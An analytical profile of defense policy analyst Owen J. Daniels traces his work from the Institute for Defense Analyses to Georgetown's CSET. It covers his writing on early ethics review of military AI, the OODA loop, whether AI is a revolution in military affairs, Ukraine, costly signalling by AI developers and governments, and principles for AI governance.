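# Owen J. Daniels: Career and Publications from the Institute for Defense Analyses to Georgetown's CSET

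## Education, first jobs and military AI ethics at the Institute for Defense Analyses (to 2021)

Owen J. Daniels is an American defense and technology policy analyst who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes warfare and how governments might regulate it. In mid-2026 he was associate director of analysis and an Andrew W. Marshall Fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to his CSET biography, he has written for *Foreign Affairs* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the BBC and the Associated Press have sought his comment on military AI.

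Daniels did most of his writing on AI at two institutions, CSET and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which are funded differently. IDA, where he worked at the start of the 2020s, is a nonprofit corporation founded in 1956 that mainly runs three federally funded research and development centers. The US government began setting up such centers after the Second World War to keep its access to wartime scientific talent, as Hunter explains in *Institute for Defense Analyses*, and uses them for long-term technical work that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot do as well. The Office of the Secretary of Defense is the primary sponsor of IDA's largest center, in Alexandria, Virginia, and the National Science Foundation and the National Security Agency sponsor the other two. IDA says this relationship with the government gives its researchers unusual access to classified information.

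CSET relies on philanthropic funding. It opened in 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, and its staff study the security effects of new technologies, especially AI. A single foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), provided the founding money, recommending $55 million over five years. In its grant write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation argued that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. CSET's *Funding Policy* also lists smaller gifts from technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. CSET's researchers take some of their subjects from policymakers' questions and choose others themselves. The center does not lobby, though its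 authors may assess which actions would serve security.

IDA studies usually answer questions for a paying government sponsor, while CSET publishes its policy research for the public. This funding matters when reading Daniels's work, because the Pentagon paid for the research behind his first article on AI ethics, and a donor with firm views about AI risk provided most of the funding for CSET, where he wrote the later ones.

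### Princeton, *Aviation Week* and the Atlantic Council

Daniels earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from Princeton University, with minors in Arabic language and Near Eastern studies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Owen J. Daniels* and CSET. Neither gives a graduation year. He appears to have then worked as a defense researcher at *Aviation Week*, an aerospace trade magazine, and later as an associate director at the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign policy think tank, before joining IDA. This order is inferred from the Atlantic Council and CSET, which both list IDA first, then the Council, then the magazine, apparently in reverse chronological order.

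At the Council he worked in the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. An undated author page from those years, The National Interest's *Owen Daniels*, lists him in the center's Middle East Security Initiative. The job suited his degree but was not closely related to AI. On the side he helped run a fellowship program at Young Professionals in Foreign Policy, a membership group, first as an assistant managing editor and by 2021 as the program's leader.

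The earliest firm dates for Daniels's career come from his time at IDA. The online magazine *War on the Rocks* identified him as a research associate there when it published Daniels and Williams's *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* on January 28, 2020. He still held that post in May 2021, according to *Owen Daniels*, a biography from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-affiliated body in Germany. By his 2022–23 fellowship at the National Endowment for Democracy, IDA was listed among his past employers. His jobs at *Aviation Week* and the Atlantic Council had therefore ended by January 2020, and he spent at least fifteen months at IDA, possibly much longer.

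### The ethics team and DARPA's patrol drone

Daniels worked in IDA's Joint Advanced Warfighting Division, which supports the commanders of forces drawn from several services. Its staff run experiments, scan for coming threats and practice red teaming, in which analysts play the adversary or attack a plan to find its flaws. IDA lists among the division's recent projects a Marine Corps machine learning strategy, a critique of the National Defense Strategy and an ethics study for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Brian Williams, Daniels's co-author, led the ethics study team. Its method, which the team called legal, moral and ethical (LME) analysis, was to check an AI or autonomous system against law and ethics during design, when engineers can still change it.

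The system was called URSA. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes its aim as using machines, supervised by ground troops, to help tell hostile people from innocent ones in a city before any soldier meets them. Lt. Col. Philip Root, the program manager, compared it to a traffic checkpoint. A soldier who sees a van approaching at 55 miles an hour has about 15 seconds to decide whether it holds explosives or children, he said in Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019). The van would look the same from outside either way, so the soldier puts out a stop sign, then perhaps a flare, and learns something from how the driver responds to each.

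URSA was to do this away from the checkpoint. A drone would spot an unknown person, fly in, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and watch the response, and it might repeat this several times. A human would then receive a record of the responses, with video and location, and decide what to do, according to Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019).

Four contractors shared $22.6 million for the first phase. Root told Nextgov/FCW that he was not convinced URSA would work and said, "We could absolutely make the situation worse." A person who ignores a drone may be deaf, and someone having a bad day may throw a rock at it. Interrogators had found that angry suspects were often innocent.

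The timing of the ethics work was new for DARPA. Root's advisory panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics met before he had signed any contractor, and then every quarter to give written technical guidance. Previously, he told Defense One, a program might have considered such questions at the end.

Daniels and Williams state that URSA was not a weapons system, and DARPA says that humans would make the final decision on any response. Both statements are accurate, but the drone's findings would still reach a soldier deciding whether to shoot. Root admitted that one could see URSA as a way of finding targets, though he disliked that view. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst on the advisory panel, made a more useful distinction in Defense One. He was comfortable with machines that present facts to people, but less so with machines that make judgments, such as whether a person is a combatant.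 URSA was close to the boundary between the two, which made it a good test for a team trying to apply ethics to design.

### "Day Zero Ethics for Military AI"

Daniels and Williams wrote their article in response to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. They start from what they call a chicken-and-egg problem. Analysts know in general what could go wrong with military AI, but the technology is too broad and too unfinished for them to identify specific problems that could be solved in advance. Published principles help only in part. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had issued a set in 2019, and the European Commission and the French armed forces had produced documents of their own. But an engineer cannot easily build "equitability" to a specification, and an assessor who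 arrives near the end of development may not be able to tell whether a system has it.

Their remedy is to do the analysis "early and often", starting long before Milestone A, the first formal decision point in Pentagon acquisition, when officials let a program move from studying concepts to maturing technology. Developers then repeat a cycle of testing, building a prototype and reviewing it for technical and ethical limits. The analysis starts so soon because early choices are hard to undo. If designers decide at the outset to rely on neural networks to interpret human behavior in images, that choice also determines how the system is likely to fail in the field and who may be hurt when it does. To judge such a choice, an assessor needs to know the system's purpose, the limits of its components, the relevant law and how well a human would do the same task.

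The article makes its argument mainly through one example. International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and, in the authors' summary, to treat an unknown person as a civilian. In the example, a system that cannot tell whether someone is a combatant or a civilian must ask a human operator before doing anything that might cause the unidentified person disproportionate harm. This turns the legal rule into engineering requirements. Designers must settle which decisions belong to the machine and which to the operator, work out the delay between decision and action, and leave the operator enough time to review what the machine proposes.

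Root's van shows how little time an operator may have. At 55 miles an hour, it covers about 370 meters in 15 seconds. If sensing, classification and transmission took ten of those seconds (an invented figure), the operator would have five to look and answer. Asking for human approval would not be a safeguard if the operator could only say yes. A designer who discovered the shortage after building the system would have few ways to recover the time.

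The authors stated the presumption of civilian status more firmly than the Pentagon did at the time. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* then denied that customary law contained any such presumption, and the department changed that passage only in July 2023. The engineering point still holds, since a system needs somewhere to refer uncertain classifications. But a team writing requirements in 2020 would first have had to decide which statement of the law to follow.

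Daniels and Williams's second proposal is that developers document the legal and ethical issues their systems raise, separately from the technical paperwork and in language a non-technical reader can follow. The model is the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of plain questions that DARPA officials already put to anyone proposing a program, such as what they are trying to do, without jargon, and what the risks are. The documents would record what the system depends on, where it could fail and what nobody has yet researched. Daniels and Williams call this explainability, but distinguish it from the usual sense of the word, which concerns the inner workings of a neural network. A step-by-step walkthrough of a mission would show where control passes between machine and human. Subcontractors would also have to use the same name for each component, because inconsistent names can keep an outside reviewer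 from understanding the system.

Third, they argue that early analysis exposes missing research while there is still time to commission it. They cite the lack of studies on how reliably AI recognizes certain human behaviors in images, a question central to URSA. Data sets that captured a particular setting mostly did not exist, so developers often had to describe the operating environment from veterans' recollections. The data sets that did exist could hide biases. Bias could also pass from the machine's output to the operator's judgment, and from the operator back into the system.

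Daniels and Williams concede that all this looks onerous. It adds costs for developers, may require new staff and documents, and may oblige the people who build, buy and use these systems to rethink their standard procedures. They reply that an ethical problem found late costs more, since it can delay acquisition or prevent deployment. Early work would also make later compliance reviews easier, and research for one system would be useful for others that rely on the same technology.

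The reply is plausible, but the article contains little evidence for it. Daniels and Williams give no cost figures, name no system that a late ethics review stopped, and describe no feature of URSA that changed because of their team's advice. The article's funding note shows that DARPA was paying them to provide the kind of service they recommended. They also don't say who prevails when the advisers and the program manager disagree. DARPA's first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications later touched on that gap in Opinio Juris' *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (2024), observing that nobody at the agency is legally liable for design choices. The scholar thinks this is right and relies instead on moral accountability at the design stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further than Daniels and Williams, proposing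 to require developers to have their design choices certified before the Pentagon awards a contract.

The Pentagon moved in a similar direction in February 2020, a month after the article came out, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The article is very unlikely to have prompted this, because the Defense Innovation Board had already recommended the principles. Staff at the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center then began writing a guide to applying them and building ethics into testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Works on Guidance for AI Ethical Principles Implementation*. In December 2021 the research organization CNA (2021) published its own tool for the same problem, a list of risk categories to consider before handing a decision to a machine.

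The department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Daniels and Williams offered their method partly as preparation for such reviews, though URSA would not have needed one because it was not a weapon. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and added the five principles to it.

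### AI and the OODA loop

*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021), his other main article from the IDA years, is also about time. It questioned the habit of describing military AI as a way to decide faster than the enemy. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who used it to explain that fighter pilots win by completing the four steps faster than their opponents. By 2021 officers and technologists were applying it to whole commands.

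Daniels has three objections to the framework. First, the idea of getting inside the adversary's loop assumes that the adversary thinks as we do and has similar information. Second, speed is a poor substitute for quality and timing, since a force can cycle so fast that it loses track of what the enemy is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the right moment. Third, a model of two pilots may not scale. A large operation contains many people in interdependent loops that run at different speeds, so a bad observation in one loop spreads to others, and it spreads further when people rush.

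A second group of objections concerned the technology of the day. Image recognition worked poorly outside the conditions it was trained on, and nobody could fully explain how deep learning systems made their choices. Better machines would not remove the whole difficulty, because people tend to defer to automated advice. Daniels also cited a 2020 wargame at RAND, a research organization, in which machine speed led to quicker escalation and the machines were worse at recognizing signals of restraint than humans might be. He thought the best early uses were in support work such as maintenance and logistics, where representative data exists and no enemy is poisoning it.

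The article is a synthesis of other people's findings, and its criticism is narrower than its title suggests. Boyd's later briefings presented the loop as a general account of conflict centered on orientation, so Daniels's criticism applies more to the speed-first reading popular among planners than to Boyd's own ideas. The remarks on image recognition have become dated, but the points about timing and escalation have lasted better because they do not depend on how good the machines are.

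Daniels also wrote a companion essay with Clementine Starling for the same NATO-affiliated center, on how the alliance could keep command of its forces if Russia disrupted its communications and movement. He returned to Boyd's ideas in *Stuck between Real and Ideal* (2024), published in a Norwegian air power journal. In 2021 Daniels expected humans to remain the most important part of the decision cycle for the foreseeable future. A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes systems that act automatically once a prediction passes a preset level of confidence. A person still sets that level in advance, but the operator, whose reviewing time Daniels and Williams wanted to protect, does not review the prediction before the system acts.

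## Arrival at CSET, the Marshall fellowship and the question of an AI revolution in war (2021 to 2023)

Daniels appears to have moved from IDA to CSET in the second half of 2021. JAPCC still listed him at IDA that May, and CSET's web page for his 2023 article *The Russians Are Getting Better* shows the date December 2021 beside his staff entry. That could be when he started or when his biography went online.

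His first known post at CSET was policy communications specialist. CSET's list of his work from this period includes two reports that each condense more than 20 of the center's publications on China's technology policy. One covers domestic measures and the other covers measures abroad. He also wrote for *Time* with Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, about the Chinese government's restrictions on foreign access to public data. In 2022–23 he was a Penn Kemble Forum fellow at the National Endowment for Democracy.

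### The Marshall prize and fellowship

Daniels's best-known work from these years began as a competition entry. In May 2021 the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation (2021) invited papers on "new revolutions in military affairs" that diagnosed a problem rather than prescribed a policy. Marshall, who set up the foundation with Jaymie Durnan, had run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, comparing America's long-term military position with that of its rivals. The competition was open to anyone and had three rounds, with $500 for up to ten semifinalists, $2,500 for up to five finalists and $10,000 for the winner. Abstracts were due on June 28, 2021, weeks after Daniels's last dated listing at IDA, so he probably had the idea for the paper before he joined CSET.

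He won the grand prize, in 2022 according to the National Endowment for Democracy, with *The "AI RMA": The Revolution Has Not Arrived (Yet)*, whose subtitle gives its conclusion. The foundation then made him its second Andrew W. Marshall Fellow, in residence at CSET from 2022 to 2024. The first, in 2021–22, was Benjamin Chang, an MIT doctoral student who studied AI and the global military balance.

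Fellows choose their own subject. According to the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, Daniels's stated theme was US technology strategy, particularly how America's partners and allies relate to its competitors. Most of his work that CSET lists from those two years is instead about China, the war in Ukraine, and the regulation of AI.

It is unclear whether the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation renewed the fellowship. CSET's *Our Team* page still gave Daniels the title in July 2026, two years after the announced term ended. But when the foundation named Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul as its CSET fellows for 2025–2027, it did not mention him. The foundation may have extended his fellowship without announcing it, or he may have kept the title after it ended.

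### Where the idea of a military revolution came from

Daniels uses "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) to mean a new combination of operations and organization, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022), an article for the online magazine *Lawfare* condensed from the prize paper, traces the idea to Soviet military writing of the 1980s.

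Soviet planners expected to defeat NATO in Europe with superior numbers, sending their forces forward in successive waves, or echelons. Their theorists saw the United States learning to find such forces from far away and hit them with precision weapons, a combination called reconnaissance-strike. A second wave would be much less useful if American weapons could destroy it before it reached the front. The theorists called this change a Military-Technical Revolution. Marshall and his colleagues adapted the idea and looked for earlier cases, including blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons.

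Marshall put less weight on technology. In one memorandum he wrote that technology only makes a revolution possible. For one to happen, armed forces must also develop new ways of operating and often reorganize.

The idea of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) had a poor reputation by the time Daniels took it up. After precision weapons helped rout Saddam Hussein's army in the 1991 Gulf War, some practitioners decided that reconnaissance-strike was *the* revolution and that technology would remove much of the confusion of battle. Two decades of counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan followed. A critic could fairly say that talk of RMAs had encouraged the faith in technology that Daniels wanted to use the concept to counter.

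Daniels replies that these practitioners misread the concept. Reconnaissance-strike was one revolution in a historical series, and Marshall had said plainly that technology was not enough. This is a good defense of Marshall, but it gives little reason to expect the next generation of officials to read the concept more carefully. Historians also identify military revolutions afterwards, when they know who lost, whereas an analyst in 2022 needed tests that would work before a war. The *Lawfare* article does not address this difficulty.

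### Four tests, applied to the United States and China

Daniels used four: technological change, military systems evolution, operational innovation and organizational adaptation. The last two concern how armed forces use the technology.

He judged that technological progress was fast but uneven in both countries. Neural networks had brought impressive advances in language, computer vision and decision support, but they were brittle outside the conditions they were trained for, open to manipulation by an adversary and often poor in settings that changed quickly. Computing power and data were expensive, and some ways of teaming people with machines could be dangerous. He added that AI research had gone through "winters" of minimal progress before. This assessment became outdated faster than the rest of the article, which came out on December 21, 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

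Military systems evolution means building the new technology into military capabilities. Daniels found activity in both countries across robotics, logistics, maintenance, cyber operations and simulation, but described it as broader than it was deep. His named examples, both American and at an early stage, were Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, and Loyal Wingman, a program for uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. Militaries also lacked clean, comprehensive data for training. He was judging from unclassified programs, which limits any finding that little has happened.

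The third test is operational innovation, or whether anyone has worked out a new way to fight. American operational concepts still relied on long-range fires, maneuver, information dominance and moving joint forces over long distances, and AI only augmented these. China's governing idea was "informatized" warfare, in which the People's Liberation Army would offset American strengths by dominating the information environment, and Daniels did not expect AI to transform that either. Some Chinese strategists were also writing about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would help dominate a "cognitive" domain that includes an adversary's psychology, perception of information and brain function. Daniels found this idea intriguing. It was theory, but it was closer to a new way of fighting than anything he reported from the United States.

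The model for organizational adaptation is the German army, which separated its tank units from the infantry so that the tanks could move at their own speed. Daniels found that neither the United States nor China had altered its military organizations because of AI. Eight months later he wrote that both had created new bureaucratic bodies to bring AI into their forces. The two statements are compatible because he defined organizational adaptation as a change in the structure of the fighting force, and a new office in the Pentagon would not meet that definition.

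AI therefore did poorly on the two tests that Marshall considered decisive. The prize paper concludes that, in the near term, AI was more likely to help complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start a new one. JADC2 is an example. American forces had wanted to connect "sensors to shooters" since the Gulf War. Software that finds a target in satellite images within seconds would make that connection much faster, but the operation would still be the one that worried Soviet theorists in the 1980s.

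### A ten-year horizon and its signposts

Daniels wrote that AI might bring evolutionary change "in the next decade or so", which runs to about 2032. He added so many caveats that the forecast is hard to disprove. He noted that some methods were advancing fast, that an unforeseen application could produce a revolutionary system, and that analysts who dismissed seemingly irrelevant research risked giving an advantage to a more creative adversary. He also thought AI could one day transform cyberwarfare or even nuclear deterrence.

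The signposts make the forecast easier to check. The early ones are technical:

- advanced development of the computing technologies that AI depends on
- learning methods that need less computing power
- progress in explainability, so that troops could trust systems whose workings had been opaque

Later signs of an AI revolution in war would come from governments. Daniels looked for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose. He also looked for dependable frameworks for testing AI, because a military that builds these probably intends to use AI at scale. The last sign was new doctrine that incorporates AI and shapes training and force development. He singled out Chinese doctrine as a guide to how much the People's Liberation Army expected from AI.

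None of these signposts has a threshold, so two analysts could disagree about whether the same testing program meant the Pentagon had passed one. The signpost about learning methods that need fewer resources may also not be necessary, since much of the progress in language models after 2022 came from using more computing power, and a rich military could have a revolution that way too. The doctrinal signpost is the best because it bears directly on how forces fight, though new doctrine may appear only when the change is well under way.

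### The aircraft carrier

Daniels's main historical evidence is the contest between the American and Japanese navies before and during the Second World War. Both had carriers and aircraft as good as any of the time. In his account, the Americans gained a decisive advantage because they found better ways to use and organize theirs. The *Lawfare* article covers this in a few sentences, and *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023), written for the defense news site *Breaking Defense*, covers it in full.

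American strategists had identified Japan as the main competitor in the Pacific as early as 1905, so the US Navy knew whom it might fight and where. In the 1920s and 1930s, officers at the Naval War College played wargames about that conflict and formed hypotheses about what aircraft could do. The fleet tested these at sea in large exercises called Fleet Problems, and officers rigorously analyzed the results. Through this cycle, the navy came to see the carrier as a means of attack in its own right, rather than as protection for battleships. Daniels contrasts this with Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who changed Japan's strategy on the eve of war partly because he lacked confidence in his own side's wargame findings.

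Supporters of the carrier still had to persuade the navy's bureaucracy to accept the evidence. Admiral William Moffett, who led naval aviation while others were calling for a separate air force, brought aviators into the regular officer corps, where they could rise to command carriers and eventually fleets. In the early 1930s he used experimental results to persuade senior officers of the carrier's offensive potential. Daniels says that the Japanese navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and that its entrenched hierarchy undervalued the carrier.

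Daniels is too hard on Japan here. The Japanese navy had its own aviation department and a career path for airmen, and in 1941 it became the first navy to gather six carriers into a single striking force, which it used to attack Pearl Harbor. Daniels also reports that Japan produced seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 while the United States produced ninety. The American figure must include small escort carriers, since the US Navy commissioned only sixteen larger ones in those two years. The gap also reflects the size of American industry at least as much as the quality of American thinking.

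His own remarks on luck further weaken the simple version of the example. The loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor arguably forced the US Navy to rely on carriers, and at Midway the Americans benefited from risky Japanese ship designs and tactics. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, the naval historian Marcus Jones traces the learning curve of US carrier aviation from 1929 to 1944, well into the war. The example still supports the modest claim that having the technology did not determine how well a navy would use it, but it is weaker as proof that peacetime organization decided the outcome.

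Daniels still drew practical advice from it. He argued that the Pentagon should experiment with AI against a specific opponent, China, in realistic conditions. Planners learn little about how an AI system would behave in a war from a wargame that assumes it will always perform well. He and Williams had earlier argued for studying a system's limits during design, and this advice applied a similar idea to whole forces. He also asked who would play Moffett's part. It was unclear how much defense officials and commanders understood about AI, and the department's size, its rotation of people between jobs and the differences between its services would all slow adoption. China had other handicaps, including a siloed military culture, little experience and a political preference for central control.

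The second, more original half of the article covers where the comparison fails. A carrier is a type of ship that one service could take charge of, whereas AI is useful in every service for navigation, image analysis, planning and much else. Daniels therefore expected any near-term revolution to be "hyphenated", for instance AI-cyber or AI-autonomy. The Pentagon's lead office for AI sat at the policy level, while the services would build most of the tools and work out how to fight with them. A tool that worked in one setting might fail in another, and sharing tools across the department could require unprecedented coordination of data and models. Private companies, outside the military chain of command, were developing the core technology faster than the Pentagon's purchasing system could absorb it. Moffett faced none of these problems on a similar scale, so his methods may be less useful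 to a modern reformer than the first half of the article implies.

### Ukraine, with Margarita Konaev

In 2023, Daniels and Margarita Konaev wrote two articles for *Foreign Affairs* about armies that were adapting at the time, whereas the carrier case was eighty years old. Konaev studied military AI and Russian military innovation, and in January 2022 she was CSET's associate director of analysis, the post Daniels later held.

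The first article, *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia*, came out in *Foreign Affairs* in March. In it, Konaev and Daniels credited Ukraine with an exceptional ability to adapt. Its soldiers had moved quickly from shoulder-fired Javelin and Stinger missiles to HIMARS, a more complex rocket launcher, and used it against Russian command posts and ammunition depots. They had also found inventive uses for military and commercial drones. Russia had adapted well in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria from 2015, but in this war, they wrote, the Kremlin relied largely on throwing more men and firepower at the enemy. While some Western experts speculated about mutiny or the fall of Putin's government, Konaev and Daniels warned against assuming that Ukraine's skill would give it the edge in the long run, because it faced a far larger army whose leaders had shown they would accept enormous losses.

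By September they had changed their account of Russia. Ukraine's summer counteroffensive had taken three months to make significant progress through Russian defensive lines, and *The Russians Are Getting Better* told Western governments to adjust their expectations to a war of attrition. Konaev and Daniels reviewed several explanations for the slow pace. Ukraine had trouble coordinating artillery, infantry and airpower. NATO had trained its troops for fast offensives, which may have been the wrong preparation for fighting Russia. Western weapons had arrived late, giving Russia time to lay mines and fortify. They also noted that Ukraine's forces still organized and supplied themselves partly on Soviet lines, and asked its allies to consider which equipment and training would best suit the way Ukraine fought. In a passage that the Atlantic Council reproduced, they wrote that Russia's learning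 process was "slow, painful, expensive, and cumbersome" but was showing results.

*Beyond Lessons Learned*, a paper from the Belgian think tank the Egmont Institute, finds that by 2026 Russia had adapted its use of drones, electronic warfare, long-range strikes and dispersed movement, despite lasting weaknesses in leadership and logistics. It attributes this to a hybrid system for learning from the battlefield, which it considers a more important innovation than any weapon or tactic. This supports Daniels's view that organization matters as much as technology. It also complicates the lesson he took from the carriers, because in Ukraine the side that adapted faster at first did not keep its advantage, and the slower side had enough men and equipment to survive while it learned.

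## Reports on AI governance with Toner, Imbrie, Murdick and Corrigan (2023 to 2024)

During his Marshall fellowship, Daniels also wrote about how governments might regulate AI, and how rival states and companies could convince one another that they would handle it safely. He did most of this work with colleagues, including Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy and an OpenAI board member; Andrew Imbrie, who taught at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service; Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director; and Jack Corrigan, then a senior research analyst at CSET. By April 2026, Murdick no longer ran the center, and CSET listed Toner as its interim executive director.

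### "Decoding Intentions" and costly signals

If a government promises that people will control its AI weapons, its rivals have little reason to believe it, because a government planning the opposite could make the same promise. Bad outcomes, including war, can follow when nobody can send a credible signal, as the political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, applied this line of research to AI. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if they fail to keep to it. They describe four kinds:

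- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, so that breaking it would do the sender harm. A developer might publicly promise to test its models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a government builds a large facility for testing AI.
- Installment costs fall later. A country might agree to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centers.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can offset them over time, depending on what it does next. A company might invest in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

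The definition fits tying hands best. Money spent on a testing facility is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. That spending is evidence of good intentions only if a government with bad ones would be less willing to pay for it, and a government that wanted more effective autonomous weapons would need testing facilities too. Chip accounting is a better example because outsiders might be able to check it.

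The first of three case studies covers signals about military AI and autonomous weapons. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline, but many more parties now send and receive signals, including the private companies that lead much of AI development and whose interests may differ from their governments'. Officials can misread a signal if they don't know enough to judge the capability behind it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore advise governments to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. They also recommend rehearsing signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors.

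Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, fits their account of tying hands, which includes a government's own policy statements. But a government faces consequences for breaking such a policy only if somebody notices, and other governments can't easily see whether an American operator had time to review a target.

Daniels and his co-authors examined American statements on "democratic AI", meaning AI designed and used with commitments to human rights, civil liberties and privacy. They found that these statements communicate real values but may unintentionally alienate partners who do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

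The study of private developers compares OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's tests of it. The authors thought the card was not very successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. The authors counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and wrote that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

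Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account in February 2026. NDTV reported that he said the company had an early Claude before ChatGPT came out, kept it back to avoid starting a race, and lost its lead in the market as a result. His account supports the authors' claim that the delay was expensive. It is weaker evidence that the delay worked as a signal, since the public could not have known about it until Anthropic disclosed it, and then had to trust the company about its motive.

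In April 2026 Anthropic used both methods at once. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too capable at hacking for general release, and gave access only to selected technology partners. This was a clearer signal than the delay in 2022 because outsiders could see the decision when the company made it.

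*Decoding Intentions* acknowledges several limits of costly signals. Some signals are unintentional, and companies may count costs differently from governments. Two signals from the same country can contradict each other, and the openness that makes a promise credible may conflict with privacy or security. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that costly signals are one policy tool among several and need to be part of a wider strategy. That December, Daniels wrote a solo article on the subject for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article, which CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarizes, discussed President Biden's October executive order on AI and the importance of clear signals in AI policy.

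### The dispute at OpenAI

The comparison with Anthropic angered Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board. Altman met Toner to discuss the paper a few weeks before the board dismissed him in November 2023, *The New York Times* reported. In an email to colleagues that the newspaper saw, he complained that the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He said he had reprimanded Toner, and called the paper dangerous to the company at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI.

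Toner made a more serious accusation in a May 2024 interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered for *Fortune* in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. By her account, Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, and they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. If so, the paper worsened an existing conflict. Altman returned within days of being fired, after OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Toner resigned.

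Altman's honesty came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." None of these accounts identifies which of the three authors wrote the passage about OpenAI, so there is no basis to credit it to Daniels.

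### "Enabling Principles for AI Governance"

In the summer of 2024, Daniels moved from studying the credibility of promises to recommending rules for the US government. *Enabling Principles for AI Governance* (Daniels and Murdick, 2024) draws on earlier CSET research to propose three principles: tracking the risks and harms of AI, preparing people to use it, and keeping policy adaptable.

Daniels and Murdick reject a single set of rules for all AI because different systems develop and fail in different ways. They argue that regulators should start with today's problems, even if the first rules need frequent revision, because the practice would prepare regulators for advanced systems whose risks nobody yet understands well. This approach depends on advanced systems arriving slowly enough for regulators to practice first, and they don't estimate how long that would take.

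They would collect reports of incidents in which AI systems hurt people or caused other damage. Some reports would be mandatory, and companies or the public would submit others voluntarily. A federal agency independent of AI developers would oversee both kinds, starting with cases such as deaths, major property damage and threats to child safety. Military and intelligence incidents would stay out of the public system.

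Daniels and Murdick expect several benefits. The public would learn about real failures, and regulators could see which harms were common and respond to them. For example, they might require developers to retest certain systems after an update, as the Food and Drug Administration continuously evaluates pacemakers. Setting up the system would also give the government experience it could use on harder questions, and other countries might copy the system.

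Daniels and Murdick classified AI harms as demonstrated, probable, ones that further study might reveal, or speculative, with the last group including threats to human existence. For harms that have not happened yet, which incident reports can't describe, they relied on better methods of testing AI models and on "horizon scanning", a continuous watch on new research at home and abroad. They thought the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, the new federal body for testing, might lack the resources for its assigned work.

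The second principle covers education. Policymakers need to know what different models do well, how they fail, and how their outputs can bias people's decisions. Workers need to know when to doubt the AI systems they use at work, and citizens need to be alert to convincing AI-generated disinformation. Daniels and Murdick suggest learning from Finland, which has tried to teach its public about AI.

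They argue for flexible rules partly because AI progress is hard to predict. Greater computing power had driven much of the recent progress in language models, but future advances might come from better algorithms or data processing that need less of it. A rule that assumed progress would keep requiring more computing power could become obsolete. Agencies could act faster by applying existing laws to the harms they already cover, such as discrimination, than by waiting for new ones. For other harms, the authors recommend frameworks that officials can revise, and name the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to managing AI risk as a model.

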